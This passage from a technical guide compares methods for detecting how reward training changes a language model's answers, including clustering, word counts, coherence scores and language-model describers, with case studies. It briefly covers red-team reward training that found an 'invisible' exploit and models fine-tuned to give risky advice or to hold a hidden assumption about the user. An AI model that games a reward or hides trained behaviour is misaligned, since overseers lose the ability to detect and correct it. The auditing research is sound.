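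They ranked noun phrases by how often a reply containing the phrase was offensive, rather than clustering the replies. Eighty-two percent of replies containing "an idiot" were offensive. Another phrase, "this joke", led them to a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in the training data.

In the same experiments, Perez and colleagues also trained the question-writing model with the offensiveness of the chatbot's replies as its reward. Under the weakest KL penalty they tried, more than 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply, up from 3.7% without reward training. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Counting how many questions contain each word is enough to find this.

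An analyst can combine the two methods by clustering the prompts, which both policies share, and counting surface features of the answers within each cluster. The invented example gives much the same result with the clusters in the earlier table. The tuned policy opens with a compliment in 50% of its answers about people's own writing and in 33% of its answers about programming. That gap has a z-score of about 3.9, so flattery is probably more common when people show the model their own work.

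## When groups are unreadable or misleading

Clustering programs and topic models nearly always return groups, whether or not the answers contain real ones. These groups can fail in two ways, which need different checks. A group is unreadable if no reader can say what its members have in common. It is misleading if it has a clear name that is false, or that is true but unrelated to what training changed. An unreadable group wastes time, but a misleading one is worse because the analyst may report it without noticing the problem.

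### Groups that nobody can name

Suppose a topic model fitted to the 2,000 answers of the invented example returns two topics, one with the top words "flour", "oven", "dough", "yeast" and "butter", and one with "note", "small", "keep", "value" and "step". The first is easy to name as baking. The second could come from answers about saving money or programming, or from answers with no common subject.

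*Reading Tea Leaves* (Jonathan Chang, David Blei and colleagues, 2009) introduced word intrusion, a test that turns this impression into a score. The tester takes a topic's five most probable words, adds an intruder that is improbable in this topic but common in another, and shuffles the six. People then pick the word that doesn't belong, and the topic's score is the share who find the intruder. Among the baking words, "invoice" stands out. Among "note", "small", "keep", "value" and "step", readers can only guess, with a one in six chance of being right. If eight people guess, four or more will find the intruder only about 3% of the time.

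Researchers had usually ranked topic models by the probability they assigned to texts not used in fitting. Chang and colleagues found that the models that predicted these texts best did not have the most readable topics, and sometimes had less readable topics than models that predicted worse.

Tests with people are slow, so most researchers use an automatic coherence score instead. A common one is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

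$$\text{NPMI}(v,w) = \frac{\log\dfrac{P(v,w)}{P(v)\,P(w)}}{-\log P(v,w)}.$$

P(w) is the share of texts in a reference collection that contain the word w, and P(v, w) is the share that contain both words. The score is 1 for words that only occur together, 0 for unrelated words and −1 for words that never occur together. A topic's coherence is the average score over all pairs of its top words.

In 2021, Alexander Hoyle and colleagues found that automatic coherence scores often ranked one topic model above others when people saw no real difference between them. Zheng and colleagues, whose topic models use a language model's internal features, call coherence scores imperfect proxies for human preferences. They also cite newer work showing that the scores don't capture whether a topic fits the documents assigned to it.

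For reward training, the choice of reference collection is a further problem. If "great" occurs in 700 of the 2,000 answers, "question" in 600, and both in 460, the NPMI of the pair in those answers is 0.53, a high score. Using Wikipedia as the reference, a common practice, would give a much lower score, because encyclopedia articles don't compliment questions. A flattery topic would then score as incoherent and a baking topic as excellent.

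Zheng and colleagues propose replacing coherence with a language model that compares topics in pairs and picks the one that better describes the documents. On eight datasets, their own topics matched or beat those of older methods on coherence, and the language model consistently picked them. This test is closer to what an analyst wants to know, but the language model may favour a fluent description over a bare list of words regardless of accuracy. Rewriting every method's topics as one-sentence summaries makes the comparison fairer, and Zheng and colleagues can also do this for word lists.

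### Fluent labels for incoherent groups

A language model asked to name a cluster will usually produce a name, because the prompt asked for one. Given ten answers about mortgages, hiking boots and spreadsheets, it might write "Practical guidance for everyday decisions", which describes most of what a chat model writes. A reader who saw only the cluster's top words would have discarded it, but the title makes it look like a finding. Allowing "UNCLEAR" as an answer, as Jiang, Sun and colleagues did, helps only if the model uses it.

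A better check is to hide the clusters and try to rebuild them from the labels alone. Jiang, Sun and colleagues did this with their maths solutions, scoring each cluster by the share of its members that a language model assigned back to the right label.

The share of a cluster's answers that the model assigns back to its label can be high even when the label is vague. Suppose there are 20 clusters of 100 answers, and the model assigns 900 of the 2,000 answers to "Practical guidance for everyday decisions", including 70 of that cluster's own 100. The share is 70%, but only 7.8% of the 900 answers belong to the cluster, compared with 5% if answers were picked at random. If the model instead assigns 95 answers to "Python error messages" and 88 of them belong, the label describes its cluster well. Analysts should therefore also report the share of answers assigned to a label that belong to its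 cluster.

This check should use answers that the labeller did not read when it wrote the names. It also helps to include a fake cluster of 100 answers drawn at random from the whole pool. Its label will probably sound sensible too, and its reassignment score shows how well a name can score when its cluster is random.

A cluster can also pass this check and still be irrelevant, like the money problems in the maths example.

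### Clear names with the wrong explanation

**K-means always divides the data into k groups, even if the data has no gaps.** If points along a line follow a single bell curve, k-means with k = 2 splits them at the middle, and the total squared distance J falls by 2/π, or 64%. A large fall in J is therefore not evidence of two groups. The two halves may even get reasonable names, such as "Casual advice" and "Formal advice", even though the answers vary smoothly from one to the other. Before naming the clusters, the analyst can run k-means on simulated points from a single cloud with the same spread as the real embeddings. If J falls just as much there, the clusters are arbitrary divisions.

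HDBSCAN can return no clusters, but its results depend heavily on the settings. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 980 combinations of settings on each of their 12 topics, with 750 metaphors per topic. The median number of clusters per topic was 32.5 with a minimum cluster size of 5, 11.5 with a minimum of 15, and 4 with a minimum of 50.

**K-means can give different groups each time it runs** because it starts from random centres. Methods that select the number of clusters automatically have a similar weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted mixture models to 650 metaphors about time and chose the number of clusters with a criterion that penalizes extra ones. Solutions with 32, 66 and 67 clusters scored almost the same.

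To measure stability, the analyst repeats the clustering with different seeds and slightly different values of k, then compares the results. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two whole clusterings agree, based on whether each run puts each pair of answers together or apart. A score of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement.

For a single cluster, overlap is easier to interpret. If the cluster has 100 answers, its closest match in a run with a different seed has 120, and 66 answers are in both, the overlap is 66/(100 + 120 − 66) = 0.43, so the cluster's membership depended mostly on the seed. The analyst should also repeat the clustering on random subsets of the prompts, since a cluster can appear with every seed and still depend on a few unusual prompts.

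Clusters need to be stable, but the most stable ones are often the least interesting. Clusters that group outputs by subject reappear every time, and so do clusters that form for the reasons below.

**The answers share a length.** Suppose 90 of the 100 answers in a cluster named "Quick facts and definitions" come from the base policy. The tuned policy answered the same prompts, but its replies to those questions are in other clusters because they run to four paragraphs and contain background, examples and advice. A reader who sees only the cluster's name and counts could wrongly conclude that the tuned policy avoids factual questions. Listing each cluster's mean length next to its name is usually enough to catch this mistake.

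**The answers share a language.** Suppose 40 of the prompts are in Spanish, and the tuned policy answers half of them in English. The cluster of Spanish answers will then contain 40 from the base policy and 20 from the tuned one. A labeller that reads a few recipes and travel plans may call the cluster "Spanish food and culture", which hides the fact that the tuned policy no longer always replies in the user's language.

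**The answers are refusals.** Refusals are short and use stock wording, so clustering can group them together whatever the request was about. A cluster of refusals about locks, medication and tax might be labelled "Legal and medical risk". If it contains 30 answers from the base policy and 70 from the tuned one, training has more than doubled the refusals, but someone reading the label would think the subject had changed. A search for phrases such as "I can't help with" would have shown the increase directly.

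**The answers are broken.** Policies sometimes get stuck and repeat a phrase until they reach the length cap. These loops may resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary answers on the same subjects, and a labeller might describe them as "Repetition for emphasis". Counting answers that hit the cap finds many of them, as does compressing each answer with ordinary file-compression software, since a loop shrinks to a small fraction of its size. Broken text can also be short. Jiang, Sun and colleagues compared LLaVA-Next, a model that handles images as well as text, with the text-only model it was built from. The share of answers containing nonsensical fragments with words such as "nobody" was 8.6 percentage points higher for LLaVA-Next.

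**A plot can show gaps that aren't in the data.** UMAP and similar methods pull each point towards its nearest neighbours and push other points away. A smooth spread of answers can therefore appear as separate islands, and the distance between two islands means little. Plotting random points from a single cloud with the same settings shows how many islands the method creates when the data have no separate groups.

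PCA has the opposite weakness, because separate groups can overlap in the plot and look like one. The plot is a projection of the data, like a shadow, so any gap in it is also a gap in the original data. Two blobs in a PCA plot therefore mean *at least* two groups.

### How uneven a cluster gets by luck

Suppose training changed nothing and the answers fall into 20 clusters of 100. If each answer is equally likely to come from either policy, independently of the others, the number of answers from the tuned policy in a cluster behaves like the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5.

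Any one cluster will split 61 to 39 or worse, in either direction, about 3.5% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.035)^{20} \approx 0.51.$$

Among 20 clusters, the most uneven one typically splits about 61 to 39 by chance. Its z-score of 2.2 passes the usual cut-off, and if a language model then gives the cluster a good name, the result looks like a discovery. After a Bonferroni correction, the split would have to reach 66 to 34 to be significant.

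Real answers are not independent, which can make the most uneven cluster more or less lopsided by chance. In a paired design, the two answers to a prompt often land in the same cluster. If 80 of a cluster's 100 answers are there with their partners, those 80 must split evenly between the policies and only the other 20 can vary. The most uneven of the 20 clusters will then be only about 55 to 45. Splits become more uneven if the analyst samples ten answers per prompt from each policy and each set of ten lands in a single cluster. A cluster of 100 answers then behaves like ten coin tosses, and the most uneven of the 20 clusters will usually be 80 to 20 or worse.

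A null split measures the effect of luck without any such assumptions. The analyst samples two answers to each prompt from the base policy, labels one A and the other B at random, and runs the whole pipeline as if A and B were different policies. The largest imbalance between A and B is then due to chance. The analyst repeats the random labelling a few hundred times and counts an imbalance between the real policies as a difference only if it exceeds the largest imbalance in, say, 95% of the repeats. The clusters don't need refitting each time, because the clustering doesn't use the labels. If each policy has only one answer per prompt, the analyst can run a similar check by swapping the two policies' labels at random within prompts, as in the word tests.

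The analyst should also pass the A and B answers to whatever writes the descriptions. Any difference it reports is false, and reading a few of these reports shows how convincing they are. The null split is worth running on the tuned policy too, because reward training often makes answers less varied, which changes the amount of noise.

A null split can only rule out imbalances caused by chance. The "Quick facts and definitions" cluster would pass this test because its 90 to 10 imbalance is real, even though the explanation for it is wrong.

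Held-out prompts are the other protection. The analyst fixes the cluster centres and labels, collects answers to new prompts from both policies, and assigns each answer to its nearest centre. The analyst then tests only the cluster that looked interesting, and only in the direction already seen. A new sample of 100 answers in that cluster will have 59 or more on the same side only 4.4% of the time if the original 61 to 39 split was luck, and about 70% of the time if 61% is the true share. The second set of prompts should be larger than the first where possible, because a test on 100 answers will miss nearly a third of real differences of this size.

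### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The dispute over a prize-winning paper, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), involves several of these problems. The paper claimed that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, whether the answers come from one model or several. In the best-known example, the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, collected 50 answers from each, embedded them, and used PCA to plot them in two dimensions. They reported "just two primary clusters", a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

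The case for their broader claim does not depend on that plot. They tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended prompts taken from real conversations. In 79% of the model-prompt combinations they reported in detail, one model's answers had an average cosine similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. People who read the prompts thought that 81% of them allowed at least three reasonable answers and that 35% allowed more than twenty. Yet similarity was only slightly lower on the prompts that people considered most open (0.80, against 0.84 on the others).

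The models also used similar wording. Asked for a description of some iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth. The 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own distinct style, all 50 would have come from one model.

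Schaeffer and colleagues published their reanalysis in September 2026. They collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models and obtained 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, though these 43 were not the 25 models in the plot. They ran a mixture model, HDBSCAN and spectral clustering on both sets.

| Method | New answers (750) | Original authors' answers (2,150) | Samples of 750 from the original answers |
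|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 31 | 42 | 16–18 |
| HDBSCAN | 11 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Spectral clustering | 14 | 4 | 1–3 |

With their main settings, every method found more than two clusters in both full sets, but some of these counts depend on sample size and settings. Two of the methods find only one to three clusters when the original answers are cut down to the size of the new set, and HDBSCAN finds two on the full set if the minimum cluster size is 50. The mixture model always finds well over two clusters, but such models can split groups too finely when the embeddings have many dimensions. Counts for the same answers range from 4 to 42, so they don't establish how many ideas the answers contain.

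The stronger evidence does not rely on embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each answer and record what the answer compared time to. Many answers contained more than one comparison, so the shares below can add up to more than 100%.

| Time is compared to | New answers (750) | New answers with one metaphor (617) | Original authors' answers (2,150) |
|---|---|---|---|
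| A river | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |

A separate copy of the model, which saw only the text, checked the labels by naming the main comparison in 100 random answers from each set. Its choice was among the recorded comparisons for all 100 of the new answers and 96 of the original ones. Both labellers were language models, so they could have made the same mistakes, but judging whether a metaphor mentions a river is not hard.

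On this evidence, the weaver is not a second cluster in either set. There is one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, such as candles, trains and glaciers. In the new set, however, 132 answers listed several metaphors instead of choosing one, and nearly all of these answers came from five of the 15 models. Of the 37 comparisons the labeller found, 26 occurred only in these answers. The effective number of comparisons, exp(−Σ p log p), where p is each comparison's share of the total, is the number of equally common comparisons that would give the same variety. It falls from 6.2 to 1.9 when these answers are removed.

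The original paper's description is therefore wrong, but its main point is rather stronger for this prompt. If nine answers in ten from 43 models use the same image, the answers are more alike than two clusters would suggest. However, time was an unusually favourable example. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 11 other topics, chosen beforehand, and a single model's answers were more alike on time than on any of them.

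They also questioned the comparison behind the similarity scores. Answers to unrelated prompts share no subject, so almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt will look similar by comparison. A fairer reference is pairs of answers to one prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs score above 0.8, depending on how the ideas are identified. The original paper reported 61% for all pairs of answers to the same prompt, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas, so some convergence remains, but much less than the gap between 0.8 and 0.1 suggests.

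Cosine similarity was a mediocre guide to whether two answers shared an idea. Given one pair of answers with the same idea and one pair with different ideas, it scored the same-idea pair higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The 50 most similar answers came from eight models, which is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the models were interchangeable, 50 random answers would come from about 22 of the 25. Eight is lower, but nobody knows how many models would appear if all 25 wrote in truly different ways.

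Neither team measured how varied people's answers are. When it announced the award, the University of Washington's Allen School (2026) suggested that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten different ones. That is a guess, and the river is among the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

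The last disagreement is about the remedy. Jiang, Chai and colleagues concluded that the problem required changes in training, partly because the sampling method had not helped. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is little evidence against other simple fixes, and that there is no good evidence that this method increases variety anyway. They tried five rewordings of the prompt, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, and all five generally spread the embeddings out. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeller could classify. But the share of answers it could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Some of the extra spread may come from more elaborate wording.

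A study of reward training can avoid part of this argument by using the base policy's answers to the same prompts as a reference. If river metaphors rise from 60% of the base policy's answers to 90% of the tuned policy's, training has narrowed the output, regardless of what people would have written. The comparison still needs content labels or word counts, because PCA plots of the two policies' answers could show the same two blobs.

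## How the cheap methods compare with language-model describers

Schaeffer and colleagues counted the answers that compared time to a river by having a language model read each answer and record its metaphor. A describer, unlike that model, isn't told what to look for, so it can report a change that nobody had thought to count. It can also report a change that didn't happen, so most describers include a step that checks their claims.

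### Propose, merge, verify

Zhong (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, gave the task a precise form. Given two collections of texts, D₀ and D₁, the program searches for a statement s that is true of texts from D₁ more often than of texts from D₀, so that

$$P_{x\sim D_1}\left[s(x)\right]-P_{x\sim D_0}\left[s(x)\right]$$

is large. This is the shift in a feature f, with f equal to 1 when the statement is true of an answer. The difference is that s can be any English sentence, such as "praises the user's question". Nobody can test every sentence, so a language model proposes candidates after reading a sample, and a second step tests only those.

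According to Xu and colleagues, the early describers train a classifier to tell the two collections apart, draw their sample from the texts that distinguish them best, and keep the proposals that separate the collections most clearly. A 2023 follow-up by Ruiqi Zhong and others, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, also gives the language model the researcher's goal.

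Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, adapted the idea to pairs of answers to the same prompt. Their program works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o reads 20 pairs, five at a time, and proposes axes along which the two models differ, such as "formal to friendly".
2. The program embeds the proposed axes and clusters them, and GPT-4o removes those that mean the same thing.
3. Two other models judge which answer in each of several hundred pairs lies higher on each axis. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.
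4. The program drops any axis on which the judges barely agree, or which barely separates the models.
5. A simple classifier uses the remaining axes to guess which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o reads pairs that the classifier got wrong and looks for new axes there.

The describer in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* relies on clustering even more. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each of 1,000 pairs separately and lists the differences. The program then clusters these differences with the pipeline from the section on grouping answers (embeddings, PCA, UMAP, HDBSCAN), and Gemini writes one sentence per cluster. The program discards any cluster in which neither model accounts for at least 65% of the differences.

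Describers and clustering overlap, and here they differ in their input. A described difference such as "is more verbose" contains nothing about bread or Python, so most of the subject matter that dominated the pooled clusters is gone before the clustering starts. This requires a language-model call for every pair.

### What the judge measures

To check a claimed difference, the judge is given a prompt, the two answers and the claim, and replies that the first answer fits the claim better, the second does, or neither does. It isn't told which model the claim favours. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* calculates two figures from the replies. Frequency, f, is the share of pairs in which the judge picks a side, and accuracy, a, is the share of those pairs in which it picks the side the claim predicts.

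These figures carry the same information as McNemar's test. In the invented example, 392 prompts have a compliment only in the tuned policy's answer and 12 only in the base policy's. A judge that made no mistakes, and replied "neither" when both answers had one, would pick a side on 404 of the 1,000 prompts. Frequency would be 40.4% and accuracy 97.0%, and

$$f\,(2a-1) = 0.404 \times 0.94 \approx 0.38$$

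gives back the shift of 38 percentage points.

Reporting only the combined score obscures large differences between claims. A claim that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1, and so does a claim that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. The first describes a rare but definite habit, while the second is hardly better than guessing. Frequency alone can also mislead. The judge must work through a series of tie-breakers before it may answer "neither", so a broad claim will apply to nearly every pair. For example, the claim that a newer Gemini model structures its answers with clear formatting and headings had a frequency of 87.4% and an accuracy of 70.0%, where chance is 50%.

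### Against differences that people had found

One way to test a describer is to run it on texts that people have already compared. In 2023 Biyang Guo and colleagues collected answers to the same questions from people and from GPT-3.5, and 200 annotators each read 100 to 200 of these comparisons. This produced ten findings, including that GPT-3.5 was more formal, expressed less emotion and wrote longer answers. Dunlap and colleagues ran VibeCheck on the same data and matched its ten best axes to the ten findings.

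By the paper's matching, VibeCheck recovered eight differences between GPT-3.5's answers and people's. It missed that GPT-3.5 may make up facts, and that GPT-3.5 sticks to the question while people drift to related subjects or respond to what the questioner probably meant.

The second miss is debatable, because VibeCheck's full list includes an axis from focusing strictly on the topic to adding irrelevant context, which sounds like much the same thing. The matching was generous elsewhere, since it paired "cautious to give advice" with the finding that GPT-3.5 shows less bias and harmful information. Three of the ten axes (longer, more thorough, more comprehensive) matched a single finding about length and detail. Someone else doing the matching could easily have arrived at a count of seven or nine.

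The failure to detect made-up facts is more serious, and Dunlap and colleagues attribute it to weaknesses in the GPT model that proposed the axes. A model that can't tell an invented fact from a real one has no basis for proposing "makes things up" as a difference. It would miss the made-up citations in the invented example for the same reason.

The judges also have trouble with some simple features. Dunlap and colleagues use Cohen's kappa to measure the judges' agreement, where 0 is agreement at chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In a comparison of Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, agreement was lowest, at 0.32, on the use of personal pronouns. A program can count these exactly, and Llama used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often. Kappa was 0.50 on whether people or GPT-3.5 wrote the longer answer. It reached 0.90 on an obvious feature, the numbered step headings in Llama's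 solutions to maths problems.

Judges can also be plainly wrong. A GPT model and a Llama model were asked which way the parabola x = ay² opens when a is negative. The GPT model correctly answered "to the left", and the Llama model answered "down". GPT-4o-mini, judging factual accuracy, chose the Llama model's answer.

With VibeCheck's axes, a classifier could tell Llama's answers from those of the other two models 80% of the time, compared with 72% for ten generic axes that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any answers. That is a fair gain, but VibeCheck did not compare its axes with counts, which can do surprisingly well on this measure. In the invented example, a rule that picks the answer opening with a compliment, and guesses at random when both or neither do, would identify the tuned policy 69% of the time. Adding length to the rule would probably make that figure much higher. Accuracy reached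 97% in the maths comparison, but a search for the step headings might have come close to that by itself.

### Three pairs of models

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* has the most useful numbers for choosing a method. It compares its describer with a method that uses sparse-autoencoder features, on three pairs of models. In each pair, both models answered the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the judge checked the claims on 500 held-out prompts. In two of the pairs, one model was a copy of the other, fine-tuned to behave in a particular way. That fine-tuning was not reward training, so the results apply to reward training only by analogy.

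The first copy, of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained on examples of risky financial advice. The describer reported that it "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". This claim had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%, so the judge picked a side in about 17 of the 500 pairs and picked the predicted side every time. Random guessing would get all 17 right about once in 131,000 attempts.

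The describer also reported, with 94.2% accuracy, that the copy's answers were much shorter, and the feature-based method did not. The researchers confirmed this by measuring average length, which was 68.1 tokens for the copy and 495.8 for the original. This is an advantage only over the feature-based method, because computing the mean length would have shown the sevenfold drop without reading any answers.

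The second pair was two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with no planted differences. Both methods showed that the newer version used more tables and headings. The researchers then ran a rule-based search and found tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers, compared with 0.7% of the older version's, and equations in 11.1%, compared with 5.2%.

The judge's figures for the claim about tables give a net shift of 10.6 points, reasonably close to the 13.2 points measured by rule. The describer did less well on equations. It only implied the change, by reporting that the older version lacked advanced formatting, while the feature-based method named the change. A standard checklist of formatting features would include tables but might well omit equations.

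The third pair was gemma-2-9b-it and a copy that researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption. Both correctly reported that the copy's answers were shorter and that some were repetitive or broken off, but these were side effects.

The researchers looked into why and found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave the assumption much chance to appear. They drew 200 answers to each of those prompts from both models, and fewer than 7% of the answers from either model assumed a woman. A larger check on 513 well-suited prompts also found no significant difference. However, the copy did behave as trained on questions such as what to wear to a wedding. The prompts therefore caused the failure, and counts would have failed on them too.

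Their check also showed that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could be inconsistent. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge labeled one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral.

On both fine-tuned copies, the describer reported that the copy made up facts more often, with accuracies of 71.3% and 72.0%. The judge's instructions forbid outside knowledge, so it could only go by how the two answers looked and would not catch a plausible invented reference. This limits what the accuracies show about the describer's apparent advantage over VibeCheck, which missed the change.

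Over all three pairs, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency. Both averaged above 87% accuracy on the fine-tuned copies. On the Gemini pair, where the differences were subtler, accuracy was 63.4% for the describer and 72.3% for the feature-based method. Three language models rated how abstract each claim was, from 1 for a single token to 5 for a general behavior. The describer averaged between 3.8 and 4.3, and the feature-based method between 2.4 and 3.5. For the same change in Gemini, the describer wrote that the newer version "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the feature-based method's claim was about pipe and hyphen characters.

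### Looking for the tokens where two models disagree

The same paper tries a method that works on single tokens. It takes an answer written by one model, feeds it to both, and compares the probabilities that they give to the next token at every position. The score at position i is

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}^{(i)}}{H_1^{(i)}+H_2^{(i)}},$$

where KL is the divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token and H₁ and H₂ are their entropies, which measure how undecided each model is. Dividing by the entropies favours positions where each model is fairly sure of itself and they disagree. From each high-scoring position, both models continue the text 20 times, and a language model describes how the continuations differ.

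The differences were nearly all in formatting. At one position in a maths answer, all 20 continuations from the newer Gemini opened an equation with two dollar signs, while all 20 from the older one used a single dollar sign. At another, the newer version always started a heading, while the older one always used bold type. The researchers suggest that token-level methods may be unable to reveal more abstract changes. They may be right, but the other methods also found mostly formatting differences in this pair. A pair with a change in behaviour, such as the risky advice, would be a better test.

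### Sparse-autoencoder features against describers

Jiang and colleagues, who clustered the maths solutions by reasoning style, also built a tool for comparing two sets of texts. For each feature, they compute the share of texts in which it is active and subtract one set's share from the other's. They have a language model write new labels for the 200 features with the largest gaps, then ask for a summary of at most ten differences. The method resembles a log-odds list, with labelled features in place of words.

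The feature-based tool was compared with two describers that use a language model to list the differences for each prompt. One describer then summarizes the lists, and the other groups them with k-means. The tests compared three recent models with nine others, a fine-tuned model with its original, and one model with and without a system prompt. A judge checked every answer and found that the differences the tool reported were larger on average than those the describers reported. The describers also used two to eight times as many tokens to generate their reports. The gap in token use was largest when many models were compared, because the tool computes an answer's features only once, while a describer has to reread the answers for every new comparison.

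*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* disputes the first result, partly because the judged size of a difference combines frequency with accuracy. The advantage mostly disappeared with the paper's improved describer. Neel Nanda is an author of both studies, so they are not independent, but the overlap makes the less flattering second result more believable.

Simple prompting does well when there is one large difference to find. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite chatbot answers in 13 tones, such as casual or organized, then tested whether each method could identify what had changed. GPT-5 graded each reply 1 if it matched the true tone, 0.5 if it was related and 0 otherwise. The feature-based method scored 0.80, and GPT-5, given both sets of answers and asked for the top difference in one sentence, scored 0.78. On film descriptions sorted by genre, GPT-5 scored 0.90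 and the feature-based method scored 0.75.

A language model can miss small patterns. To test this, the researchers mixed ten generated texts into 990 ordinary ones. The ten contained odd combinations, such as Croatian with a lot of emoji, or the rules of baseball in slang. The model read all 1,000 texts and listed up to ten correlations. The researchers repeated this ten times, shuffling the texts each time. Even at a temperature of zero, the model found the planted combinations in some orders and missed them in others. The feature method flagged them regardless of order, because it counts how often two features occur in the same text. But it also flags many other pairs, which a person has to read through.

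The describer missed a real pattern in 10,000 of the examples used to fine-tune Tülu 3. Features for maths and lists in the prompt tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answer, because answers to maths problems contained the stock line "I hope it is correct". Tülu 3 learned the line and sometimes also used it in coding answers, mostly when the problem had several parts and a named character. A count of closing phrases could have found the line, since its wording never changes. Finding which prompts triggered it would have taken a second step, such as counting within clusters of prompts.

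Xu and colleagues tested direct prompting on their artificial sets of bill summaries. When the topics of interest were evenly spread between the two sets, as they are in a paired design, the language model scored an F1 of 0.325, compared with 0.394 for selecting sparse-autoencoder features and 0.248 for a random baseline. Telling the language model which topics mattered raised its score to 0.410, about the same as the features. In the most uneven setting, the language model's score fell to 0.090, well below the random baseline's 0.228. A describer reading a paired sample avoids the worst of this drop, which is a good reason to keep the design paired.

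### Clustering and phrase lists on the same test

Only one set of experiments directly compares ordinary clustering with describers, and it uses social-science texts, not model outputs. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked what distinguishes headlines that people click on, good restaurant reviews from bad ones, and Republican speeches in Congress from Democratic ones. Their method, HypotheSAEs, trains a small sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of the texts, selects the 20 features that best predict the outcome, and has a language model describe each one.

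They compared it with BERTopic and two describers. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its units. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples, asks for hypotheses, and revises them using the examples they get wrong. Every method produced 20 statements per dataset, and GPT-4o-mini marked which held-out texts each statement was true of. A statement counted if it was still a significant predictor of the outcome in a regression that included the other 19, after a Bonferroni correction.

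| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Congress | Total out of 60 | Cost on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

BERTopic matched the two describers at less than a fiftieth of the cost of either (at January 2025 prices). The describers were at some disadvantage because Movva and colleagues limited them to 20,000 speeches to save money, while the other methods used 114,000. BERTopic was also far better than either describer at recovering known topics in sets of Wikipedia articles and bills.

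The headline dataset has the paired design. Each item is two headlines for the same article, one of which attracted more clicks, so only the phrasing differs. BERTopic produced one useful statement out of 20 on this dataset, compared with 12 and 10 on the other two, where the subject often separates the groups. Clicks are hard to predict, and the language-model describers also did badly on the headlines, with five and three useful statements. Even so, this is the best evidence available that clustering by subject fails when the two sides share their subjects.

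Movva and colleagues also compared their statements with a list of phrases from a well-known earlier study of Congress, 150 typical of Republicans and 150 typical of Democrats. Given one speech from each party, a classifier using only counts of those phrases ranked the two correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding 33 statements from HypotheSAEs raised this to 74%, and 28 of the 33 improved predictions beyond what the phrase counts achieved.

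The statements carried information that the phrases lacked. One of the 300 phrases was "oil companies", which marked Democrats, and the corresponding statement was that the speaker "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". A word list doesn't show whether the speaker is criticizing or praising. But the 300 phrases were fixed in advance, which makes them a weak substitute for a log-odds ranking over the whole vocabulary of the texts being compared. It is unknown how much of the gap such a ranking would have closed.

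### Which method finds which change

None of these experiments compares log-odds ratios or plain clustering with a describer on answers from before and after reward training, and none uses an overoptimized policy. The table below therefore relies on reasoning and on results from other kinds of comparison. Cells marked E are based on an experiment, and cells marked R are based only on reasoning.

| Change after training | Counts chosen in advance | Log-odds word list | Clusters of pooled answers | Describer |
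|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock opener | Yes, if the phrase is on the list (R) | Yes, over the first few words (R) | Mostly no (E) | Probably, as a remark on tone (R) |
| Lists and tables | Yes (E) | Only if the cleaning keeps their markers (R) | Rarely (R) | Yes (E) |
| Emoji | Yes (E) | Only if the word splitter keeps them (R) | Unlikely (R) | Probably, if common (R) |
| Length | Yes, with a figure (E) | No, the formula divides length out (R) | Misleading, under a label about subject (R) | Yes, without a figure (E) |
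| Tone | Only through signs such as exclamation marks (R) | Partly (R) | No (E) | Yes (E) |
| Hedging | Listed phrases only (R) | Yes, through words such as "might" (R) | Unlikely (R) | Yes (E) |
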